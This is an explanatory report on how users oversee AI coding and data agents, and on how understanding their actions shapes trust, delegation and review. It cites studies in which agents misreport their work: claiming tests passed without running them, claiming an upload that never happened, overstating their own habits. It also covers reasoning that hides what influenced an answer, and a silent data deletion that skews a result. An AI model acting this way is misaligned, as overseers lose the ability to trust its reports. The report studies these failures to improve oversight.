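# How understanding an AI agent's actions affects delegation, oversight and productivity

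## What agents do for users and why it is hard to follow them

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a task in ordinary language, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. Given a faulty program, an agent opens the files, changes them and runs the program again, while a chatbot only gives advice. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, likewise define a software agent as a system that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, which excludes tools that only complete lines of code as someone types.

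Programmers took up agents early, and much of the research on supervising agents concerns programmers. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey of software developers, 31% of respondents reported using agents, and in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Someone who hands work to an agent has to decide whether to accept what it did and how much work to give it next time. Both decisions depend on what that person can find out about the agent's steps.

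### One task from request to report

Suppose an invoicing program produces wrong totals, and one of its automated tests (small programs that check the main program's output) fails. The developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the bug and submit the change. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what follows as a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. The agent might run the tests, read the error output, find, read and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. The language model uses each tool's output to choose the next step, and one request can lead to dozens of actions.

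The developer sees only the one-sentence request they typed, but the model also receives other text, such as the project's instruction files, notes from earlier sessions and reminders that Claude Code inserts automatically, for example about how to sign a change. Anthropic's guide warns that the agent may therefore follow a rule the user never wrote.

The developer can ask for a plan first. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in which the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, normally without editing the source code. The developer can approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but check every edit, send the agent back to planning, or rewrite the plan in a text editor. But the agent still chooses each step in light of the one before, so an unexpected error can lead it to do things that weren't in the plan.

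Once work begins, the developer can watch the agent's actions, stop it with a key press or type a correction. It is harder to follow work that the agent passes to a subagent, a second instance that works separately and returns only a summary to the first. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) said of subagents' activity and instructions that "you can't really perceive that". It is also harder to see which instructions the agent still has. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session grows too long, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and detailed instructions from early on may drop out. A developer who began by ruling out any change to the tax table may not notice that the summary has left out that rule.

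The agent may stop and show a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's manual mode, prompts appear before most file edits, network connections and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The prompt shows the action but not its consequences, which the user has to work out. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without changing the code the developer later reviews. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved an action and got a different result from the one they expected.

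How often an agent asks the user for approval depends on the product and its settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. With the usual settings for a project under version control, Codex reads and edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but requests approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have, since 14 August 2026, started in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. A developer who keeps that default sees few routine approval prompts.

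The task ends with passing tests, the agent's account of its work and a set of changed files, which the developer can inspect line by line before merging them into the shared code. The agent also leaves a longer record of how it worked. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the developer's machine. GitHub's Copilot agent keeps a session log that shows its reasoning and the tools it used. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, each recorded change links to that log, so a reviewer can look up why the agent made it. In this report, "trace" means everything of this kind that a user can see: plans, actions, stated reasons, screenshots and results.

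The developer can also easily reverse a bad edit, because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it. These copies cannot reverse actions on a remote database or a live website.

### Why the trace is hard to read

Most of what the user misses in this example is in a log that they could open. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents are hard to follow partly because they produce reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can meaningfully review them, and spread them over components that can change or disappear. The user may be unable to find out even simple things, such as why the agent picked one tool over another.

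It can also be hard to tell which of an agent's many steps mattered. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that drops incomplete records when analysing data. The choice may be reasonable, but it changes the population that the results describe, and the evidence for it is scattered across messages, tool outputs and files. In another example, an agent scores answers by similarity of meaning when the specification required an exact match. The program still runs and reports a score, but the score no longer measures exact matches.

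Software can pass its tests despite such changes. To build a benchmark for automated monitors, Sun and colleagues planted 500 substitutions in documented software projects. They kept a substitution only if the project's existing tests still passed and a new test, written for the documented behaviour, failed. These are silent defects, meaning faults that raise no error message and pass the checks the user can see. The planted examples show that ordinary test suites can miss such faults, but not how often agents introduce them. The benchmark also draws on real coding sessions in which users later objected to an agent's choice. In one, a routine cleanup step endangered saved data that the user wanted to keep.

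Agents' explanations of their own work can be unreliable. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers, and found a gap between what agents reported doing and what they did. One developer's impression was that about 10% of the explanations were wrong and that the agent sounded equally confident whether it was right or wrong. The interviewees also found code harder to understand when they had not written it. Each time the agent corrected a mistake, they felt they had to reread the whole change because the correction might have altered something else.

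### Delegation, autonomy and oversight

Delegation means handing a task to an agent before seeing the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a fuller definition, in which the person who allocates a task also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Current coding agents fit this definition only partly, because the developer gives the agent authority to edit files but someone at the company is still accountable for the results. GitHub reflects this split by listing the agent as the author of a change and the person who started the task as co-author.

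Autonomy is how much an agent may do without asking. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade it by the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and a consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent meets a failure or a risky action, and an observer can only watch and switch the agent off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea of graded autonomy to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. When Wu and colleagues tested the five roles in a draft questionnaire, developers found them slow and difficult to interpret, and the final version asked for a simple rating between close supervision and independent work. In practice, autonomy is a setting that a Claude Code user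 can change mid-task with a keystroke.

Oversight covers everything a user does to direct, watch, stop and check an agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues sort it into four kinds of work:

- a priori control, such as listing files the agent must never delete
- co-planning, in which user and agent settle the approach together
- real-time monitoring of the agent's actions
- post hoc review of the finished result

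Review here means checking an action or a result before accepting it, which includes answering a permission prompt as well as reading the final code. Much oversight happens before review. A developer who spends twenty minutes writing instructions has done part of the work of supervision before the agent starts.

### The argument in four premises

Kukreja (2026) argues in a single paragraph of *Do you trust your AI agent?* that users who stop understanding an agent lose confidence in it, hesitate to give it anything critical, and add manual checks until the productivity gain is gone. This seems plausible, but the post contains no measurements. It appeared on the blog of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code-review agents and so has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument is still useful because it can be split into premises that research can test one at a time.

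1. Not understanding what an agent did lowers a user's confidence in it. It would count against this if people who saw less of the trace were just as confident as people who saw more, or if a fuller view made people less confident by exposing mistakes. Users might also judge an agent by its results and never form a view about its steps.

2. Low confidence keeps users from delegating critical tasks, meaning tasks where a mistake is costly or hard to undo. Contrary evidence would be users who hand over such work despite their doubts, perhaps to meet a deadline. So would users who are confident in an agent and still keep the work, because they are personally responsible for it or because the data is confidential.

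3. Low confidence leads users to add review. This fails if doubtful users approve work without reading it, or if the amount of checking follows company rules and the time available, whatever the user thinks of the agent. Some doubtful users may simply stop using agents, which adds no review at all.

4. The added review cancels the productivity gain. To test this, researchers have to time the whole job, including briefing the agent, reviewing its work and repairing it. If the job still takes less time than doing it by hand, the premise is false for that job. A finding of no gain is not enough to support it either, since an agent that produces unusable work wastes time even when nobody reviews it carefully.

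A user who lacks confidence in an agent can either keep a task or delegate it and check the work. Low confidence could therefore reduce the benefit of agents in two ways, because users may delegate fewer tasks and may spend more time checking the ones they do delegate. Evidence for one effect is only weak evidence for the other. Each step in this argument is also a causal claim. A survey in which wary users report more checking would be consistent with the argument, but working on dangerous systems could produce the same result by making users both warier and more likely to check.

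### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

The worry is older than AI agents and comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined chemical plants, power networks and aircraft cockpits where computers had taken over routine control. Designers who saw human operators as unreliable automated what they could and left the operators to do the rest. The operators also had two new duties, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

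Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators less able to step in when it fails. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may be out of practice in an emergency, when the job demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people build it by acting and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor replacement. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those on manual control would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called to a sudden failure has no such time.

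Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log was a traditional remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge saw a more serious problem when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, because nobody can then check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, and if the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has "an impossible task".

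Bainbridge also argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that makes it less technically efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a result cannot trace back through the decisions to find where the disagreement begins. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

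Mitchell and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents. They argue that people who delegate more of their work gradually lose the skills they need to supervise it, so oversight weakens. Their position paper describes the evidence from agents themselves as still emerging. The comparison with a control room is also imperfect, because Bainbridge was mostly concerned with operators who had to act within seconds or minutes, and granted that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A proposed code change can usually wait until someone has time to study it, but once a command that deletes a live database runs, there is no time to study it.

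## What it means to understand what an agent did

A user who wants to understand an agent's work may need to know what the agent did, why it did it, what it assumed or left undone, and whether the result serves the user's purpose. A user can know one of these without knowing the others. An agent can also report its actions accurately and still omit the decision that matters most.

### A true report and a wrong figure

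Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for the average yearly spending of the shop's 1,000 customers. The agent replies that it "cleaned the data and computed average spending", and gives the figure 57.5. In 200 of the records the customer's age or postcode is missing, although the spending is there. The agent deleted those records and averaged the remaining 800. The average for all 1,000 customers is 50, and the deleted customers average only 20, perhaps because occasional shoppers rarely fill in their details. The other 800 therefore average

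(1,000 × 50 − 200 × 20) ÷ 800 = 57.5

The reported average is 15% too high. The error of 7.5 equals the share of customers deleted (0.2) times the gap in average spending between the customers kept and those deleted (37.5). If the deleted customers had spent as much on average as the rest, the deletion would not have changed the result. An owner who knows that 200 records are gone still can't tell whether the average is wrong without knowing how those customers' spending compared with the rest.

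Nothing in the agent's report is false, since "cleaning" often includes deleting incomplete records.

| What the owner might know | In this example |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | It deleted 200 records and averaged the other 800. |
| Why | Empty fields can cause errors in later steps, and deleting incomplete records avoids them. |
| What it assumed or left undone | It assumed that customers with missing details spend like the others, and never compared the two groups. |
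| Whether the result serves the purpose | It doesn't if the owner wants to forecast revenue from all customers, because the forecast would be 57,500 instead of 50,000. It does if the owner is planning a mailing to customers with complete details. |

An owner who finds the deletion command in the log learns what the agent did, but may still miss the assumption behind it. The log lists the commands the agent ran, so a comparison the agent never made doesn't appear there. Similarly, the agent may be unable to judge whether 57.5 is the right figure if the owner never explained what the figure was for.

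### Situation awareness

In human factors, the standard account of what an operator needs to know comes from Mica Endsley's research on pilots and other operators. Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) uses these levels to sort what an agent can show its user into its current state, the goals and constraints behind its decisions, and its planned actions and their predicted outcomes. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes an older adaptation of Endsley's levels, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which also includes the chance of failure among the predictions.

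In the shop example, perception is knowing that the agent deleted 200 records. Comprehension is understanding why it deleted them, what it assumed and what both mean for the owner's forecast. Projection is foreseeing that the shop will order too much stock if the owner relies on the forecast.

Endsley's levels are an imperfect fit because they describe people following a situation as it develops. A pilot can see a fuel gauge fall, but no display shows a comparison that an agent left out. Asking the agent a question can reveal the omission. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) recasts the three levels as "what", "why" and "what if" questions to an agent. If the owner asks what the average would have been with the incomplete records included, the answer is 50, and the problem is obvious even to someone who can't read code.

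### Predicting the next run

An owner who knows everything about this run may still not know what the agent will do next month. A language model can respond to the same request in different ways, so an agent that deleted incomplete records once may keep them the next time, or stop and ask. The owner needs to understand only this run to accept the figure, but has to predict how the agent will behave to decide what to delegate next.

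Asking the agent about its habits is a poor way to make that prediction. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' multiple-choice answers about their own behaviour with what they did on everyday tasks. In 96.4% of answers, the models reported that they explicitly admit a mistake when they correct it, but they did so in only 22.9% of observed cases. They reported delivering complete, usable work in 97.9% of answers, but did so 57.0% of the time. The models sometimes underrated themselves too. In 67.9% of answers, they reported being inconsistent in keeping to a user's constraints across several outputs, but they were inconsistent in only 27.4% of observed cases.

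An agent's instructions predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared the standing instructions of a conversational agent that helps people reflect with the agent's replies. In one of the two studies, 72% of replies kept to the two-sentence limit, and scripted endings appeared in 98% of sessions. The instructions also told the agent not to be overly agreeable, yet it affirmed what the user had said in 51.7% of turns, or roughly a third counting only praise with real content. If coding and data agents behave similarly, which this study did not test, the shop owner would get a more predictable result from "ask me before deleting more than ten records" than from "be careful with missing data".

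### Felt and tested understanding

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they wrote the explanations. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

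One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work. For example, a reader who recognises the phrase "cleaned the data" may not notice that they couldn't say which records the agent removed. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so ratings may fall partly because people lose confidence more broadly, rather than because they find a particular gap.

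Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested the illusion on explanations of an AI system. In their online study, 107 people saw a model's predictions of whether borrowers would default on a loan. They then saw similar predictions with coloured cells showing how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Their average self-rated understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 out of 7. Next, they wrote down how they thought the model worked and tried to predict its output in eight cases. They got an average of 2.66 right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their ratings changed little after the writing or the test, but fell to an average of 3.64 after they saw their scores. In a second group of 40 people, who worked with a moderator present, ratings fell earlier, after the written explanation.

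The timing of that drop is worrying for users of agents. The online participants corrected their view of themselves only when someone showed them their mistakes, and a silent defect gives the user no such feedback. The result is also a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people how well they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and raised perceived trust. These ratings don't show that anyone could predict the system better.

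Self-ratings can still be informative. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half worked with an agent that edited their code, and half with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. The students then answered questions about their own code from memory, such as which functions it contained and what a given snippet was for. The agent users had finished the game faster and more accurately but scored much lower on these questions, even though they had seen a summary of the agent's work and could inspect each change before accepting it. They also knew that they understood less, since students' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their scores.

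*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports more mixed results from an experiment with 35 students, academic staff and developers. Participants wrote one short program by themselves and another with a chat assistant, then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in both programs and in a third they had never seen. They found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the code they had produced with the assistant and 66.9% in the unseen code. Participants who rated their understanding higher tended to find errors faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings rated their understanding of the two programs they had produced equally, even though the group as a whole found more errors in the code written without the assistant.

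Both experiments tested knowledge of the finished code. Someone could pass such a test without knowing which alternatives the agent had rejected or what it had failed to check. Users mostly depend on the agent's own account to learn these things.

### What agents' closing reports contain

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of an agent's work its final message describes. The researchers used a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions that developers recorded in their own projects, 83% of them with Claude Code. For each session, they compared up to three records: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls (355,942 across all sessions), and its final message to the user. A language model extracted the planned steps and the claims in the final message, and the researchers matched the claims to log entries.

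The average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session. This is unsurprising, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, and readers rarely want to hear about every file the agent opened. The measure treats all actions as equally important, so it can't show whether reports leave out the ones that matter. In a second test, a language model used only the report to estimate how many actions of each type (reading, writing, running commands and so on) the agent had taken. Its average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

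About 63% of the claims described an action and 32% an outcome, such as passing tests. Only about 5% described something the agent had not done. In the shop example, such a claim would be "I did not check whether the deleted customers differ from the rest."

Some of the agents' claims had no support in the log. In one report, the agent said that all tests had passed, but it had searched through the test files and never run them. In another, the agent said it had uploaded its changes, but the log contains no upload. The study gives no reliable rate for such claims, because the language model that judged them agreed poorly with a human coder and was too lenient towards the agents.

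In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. This was no sign of bad work: departing from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. The researchers also asked whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what happened. They reduced all three records to sequences of action types and calculated

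repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of the report

where LCS is the length of the longest series of action types that appears in the same order in both records, possibly with other actions in between. A positive value means that the report matches the plan better than the log. The median was zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive value. The index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret as reports drifting back towards the abandoned plan.

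Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, though. The index can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because a log that contains every planned step in order also contains any series of steps that the report shares with the plan. The finding is therefore weaker evidence of misleading reports than it first appears.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Users can establish what an agent did from a log, but their only source for its reasons is what the model writes. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. This reasoning is faithful if it matches the process that actually produced the answer.

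Researchers often test faithfulness with hints. They give a model a multiple-choice question, add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and look at the cases where the model switches to C. If the reasoning then argues for C without mentioning the professor, they usually count it as unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The written steps looked like an ordinary solution, but an analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate value that would fit. The paper also reports that models sometimes make a mistake in the written steps and still reach the right answer without mentioning a correction, so the answer must have come from computation that isn't in the text.

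It also matters which text the user reads, because someone who reads only the final message can miss an influence that is explicit in the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared models' reasoning with their final answers. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning passages and in none of its answers. Another, Step-3.5-Flash, did so in 97.8% and 3.0%. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword matching, but the gap is large. The paper's overall estimate of faithfulness also depends on the scoring method, and was 69.7% with one automated judge and 82.6% with another. In many products, the user can't read the full reasoning anyway. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection, only 11.5% of sessions contained any reasoning, and the typical passage was 40 characters long.

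*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that searching for certain words can mislead because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on it. Its experiments used small models, with three to eight billion parameters, on standard question sets. Faithfulness also seems to depend on how hard the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the problem, and other work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in the reasoning to test whether the model follows them, and concludes that the difficulty of the task influences how much the reasoning affects the answer.

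Given these findings, an agent's stated reasons are useful clues to why it acted, but not reliable proof. They are probably least reliable for routine choices, such as deleting incomplete records, that a model can make without reasoning in writing. If the agent said it had deleted the records "to ensure accuracy", the shop owner could confirm from the log that 200 were gone, but would learn little about what led to the deletion.

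### When checking the outcome is enough

A sceptic could reply that users don't need any of this, since people rely on calculators without knowing how they work and judge a building contractor by the finished kitchen. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* distinguishes knowing how to operate a device from knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker "works" usually wants to connect a phone to it, not learn about radio waves.

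Users rarely need to know how a language model computes its output, and the objection is right about that. But the shop owner's problem came from a choice the agent made about the owner's data, and a human assistant who silently dropped a fifth of the customers would have caused the same trouble. The comparisons also depend on unstated assumptions. People seldom check a calculator's answers because they trust it to perform a precisely defined operation the same way each time. A homeowner can try the taps in a new kitchen but can't see the wiring behind the plaster, which is why building inspectors may look at it before the wall is closed.

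Checking the outcome works well when users can recognise a good result more easily than produce one, and when the result shows every important change the agent made. Web page layout is a good example. Some students in Balepur and colleagues' study felt no need to review the agent's edits because they could see the game running in a preview. The consequences of a mistake matter too. Eleven participants in Oertel and colleagues' study were more comfortable leaving a task to the model when the task was simple, non-critical or easy to verify, and were also more willing to accept a weaker understanding of the code in such cases.

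The approach fails for the average of 57.5, because a wrong average looks like a right one. It also fails when an agent deletes data or exposes a password on the way to a good result. Sun and colleagues showed, by planting faults, that passing software tests doesn't guarantee correct work either.

Sometimes the user can find a better outcome to check. If the shop's accounts show total sales of 50,000, the owner can multiply 57.5 by 1,000 customers, get 57,500 and see that something is wrong without reading the log. For many tasks, though, the user has no independent figure and doesn't think of making such a comparison.

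Users who have to continue an agent's work themselves also need to understand it. In a second task, Balepur and colleagues had their students add features to the game with only the chatbot to help. The students who had used the agent started with better code but understood it less well, and they did about as well as the others.

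## How trust, confidence and reliance are defined and measured

Kukreja argues that what users understand affects how confident they feel, which in turn affects the work they hand over. Confidence is an attitude and handing over work is a behaviour, so a study must measure both to show whether low confidence makes people withhold critical tasks.

### Attitudes and actions

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the one trusting is vulnerable. Vulnerability matters because someone who loses nothing when the agent fails has no need to trust it.

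In older research on organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This definition makes the second premise nearly a tautology, because people who are unwilling to expose themselves to an agent's mistakes are unwilling to give it tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. Lee and See's definition leaves the premise open to testing because it separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

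Trust can rest on beliefs about how well a system performs, how it works or what its makers built it for. The first premise is mainly about how the system works. But a user can also trust an agent because of its past results, and Lee and See argue that trust guides people most when a system is too complex to understand fully. If so, a user who can't follow what an agent is doing may depend more on trust without trusting the agent any less.

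Confidence is narrower than trust. It is a user's judgement of how likely the agent's result, or their own verdict on that result, is to be right. Someone can be confident that an agent will produce a correct spreadsheet and still not trust the agent, because they fear it will upload the data somewhere.

Reliance means accepting what the agent did, for whatever reason. A developer with a release due in ten minutes may rely on an agent without trusting it, merging its fix unread despite suspecting that it is faulty. A bookkeeper may trust an agent that has prepared correct payments for months but still check every payment because the firm's rules require it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What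 They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI systems' competence, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on them heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking them.

Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Lee and See describe failures from both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Trust should also be specific, so that a user who trusts an agent to lay out a web page doesn't automatically trust it with statistics.

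Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found that trust in the same agent varied by task, which a single trust score would not show. In their study, 20 computer science students used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Average trust ranged from 3.10 out of 5 for writing and sending an email to 3.95 for comparing internship offers.

### Questionnaires and their biases

In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) catalogued thirty ways of measuring trust, including questionnaires, observed behaviour and bodily signals such as heart rate. They found that researchers most often wrote their own questions, often a single question about how much the participant trusted the system. Such questions are quick, but results are hard to compare when the wording differs between studies. Kohn and colleagues also warn that some popular published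 scales may be flawed.

Jian and colleagues introduced the most widely used published trust scale in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and the other seven are mostly positive, such as "The system is reliable". To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that 1 becomes 7, and average all twelve.

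This method can make lukewarm users look trusting. Take someone who sees no sign of deception or harm and answers 1 to the first five statements, but has no strong view of the agent's merits and answers 4 to the rest. Their score is

(5 × 7 + 7 × 4) ÷ 12 = 5.25

which is well above the midpoint of 4, although they expressed only middling trust. The scale counts a lack of suspicion as trust.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the Jian scale on descriptions of AI systems and derived a three-item version. The three items measure whether people feel confident in the system, find it reliable and think they can trust it. In one study, 182 people read about an assistant that had helped them choose a phone plan, either well or badly. On the short scale, average trust was 2.66 for the bad assistant and 5.22 for the good one. On the full scale,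 the averages were 3.45 and 5.05. The bad assistant may have scored higher on the full scale because people who don't suspect deception get credit for trust.

McGrath and colleagues also found that the trust and distrust statements form two separate groups. People may be able to both trust a system and be wary of it, or the split may only be a side effect of the reversed wording.

The short scale is easier to repeat after each task, which helps when trust varies by task. But none of its statements covers integrity, meaning whether the system acts fairly and in line with the user's goals. This could matter for agents, since a user may think an agent is highly competent and still expect it to ignore a limit. In a further study, however, short-scale scores fell from 5.30 to 2.92 when the assistant favoured paying sponsors, so people seem to consider integrity even when they aren't asked about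 it directly.

### Do trust scores predict what people do?

In McGrath and colleagues' phone-plan study, short-scale scores strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant. The scores explained a further 23% of the variation in stated intentions after accounting for age, education, gender, general tendencies to trust and the assistant's described performance. However, the participants never used the assistant. They also answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so those who agreed that "I can trust the AI assistant" may have said they would follow its recommendation partly to be consistent.

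The link was weaker in an experiment that recorded decisions. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a conversational assistant, and only trust in its competence predicted whether people sided with it. That trust had a standardised coefficient of 0.209, compared with 0.479 for people's prior opinion.

Even if trust consistently predicted reliance, that would not show that trust leads to good decisions. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with advice from an AI system. Those who trusted the system more were slightly more likely to correct a wrong answer when the advice was right, but also slightly less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05), so trust did not help them tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees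 and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and likewise concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

All these results concern advice. Pochampally and colleagues studied an agent that acted, but they collected students' ratings and written comments and did not measure how much the students checked its work. The students trusted the agent most when it compared internships, yet their wish to check its work was second highest for that task out of five (3.65 out of 5, against 3.15 for planning a schedule). The differences between tasks in the wish to check were not statistically significant, so it did not clearly rise or fall with trust. Because the researchers assigned all the tasks and the students gave their ratings afterwards, the study can't show whether trust affects what people choose to delegate.

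### Stated confidence

Confidence is easier to check than trust because researchers can compare it with the truth. They can ask the user for the probability that an agent's result is right, or that the user's own verdict is, and then calculate

confidence gap = average stated confidence − share that was right

A user who averages 90% confidence in their verdicts and gets 76% of them right has a gap of 14 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A negative gap means underconfidence.

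A user's confidence may not be useful even when the gap is zero. If an agent is right 80% of the time and a user says "80%" about every result, the gap is zero, but the answers don't show which results to check. Overconfidence about hard cases can also cancel out underconfidence about easy ones. Researchers can detect both problems by grouping answers by stated confidence and calculating the gap in each group.

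It also matters whether a question is about the agent's ability or the person's own. Kohn and colleagues describe an older measure that pairs people's trust in an automatic controller with their confidence in doing the job by hand, and predicts that they will use the controller when their trust in it is higher than that confidence. By this logic, a novice may delegate a task to an agent they have little confidence in because they have even less in themselves, and an expert may keep the same task despite thinking well of the agent.

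### Counting what users accept and reject

Behavioural measures avoid the problems of self-report. The simplest is

acceptance rate = results accepted ÷ results reviewed

It shows how much a user relies on an agent, but not whether they accept the right things. For that, researchers need to know which results were faulty, so that they can calculate

detection rate = faulty results rejected ÷ all faulty results

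false-rejection rate = correct results rejected ÷ all correct results

correct verdicts = (correct results accepted + faulty results rejected) ÷ all results

Suppose an agent produces 100 results, 80 of them correct, and three users each decide which to accept. User B accepts all 100 without reading them. Users A and C each accept 92 and reject eight.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
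| Right results accepted | 78 | 80 | 74 |
| Wrong results accepted | 14 | 20 | 18 |
| Right results rejected | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong results rejected | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Detection rate | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| False-rejection rate | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 80% | 76% |

A catches three times as many faults as C, but a company that logged only acceptances would think they supervise the agent equally well. C gives fewer correct verdicts than B, who does no review.

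Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, provide a way to judge such figures, by asking what a user would achieve by rejecting results at random. Eight random rejections would include 1.6 faulty results on average, for 75.2% correct verdicts. C's 76% is barely better. Schoeffer and colleagues also measure quality by where a user falls between the worst and best scores possible for a given number of rejections:

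reliance quality = (correct verdicts − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

With eight rejections, the score can range from 72%, if all eight rejected results were right, to 88%, if all eight were faulty. A's score of 84% is (84 − 72) ÷ 16 = 0.75 of the way up that range, and C's is 0.25 of the way up. Rejecting results at random would average 0.20.

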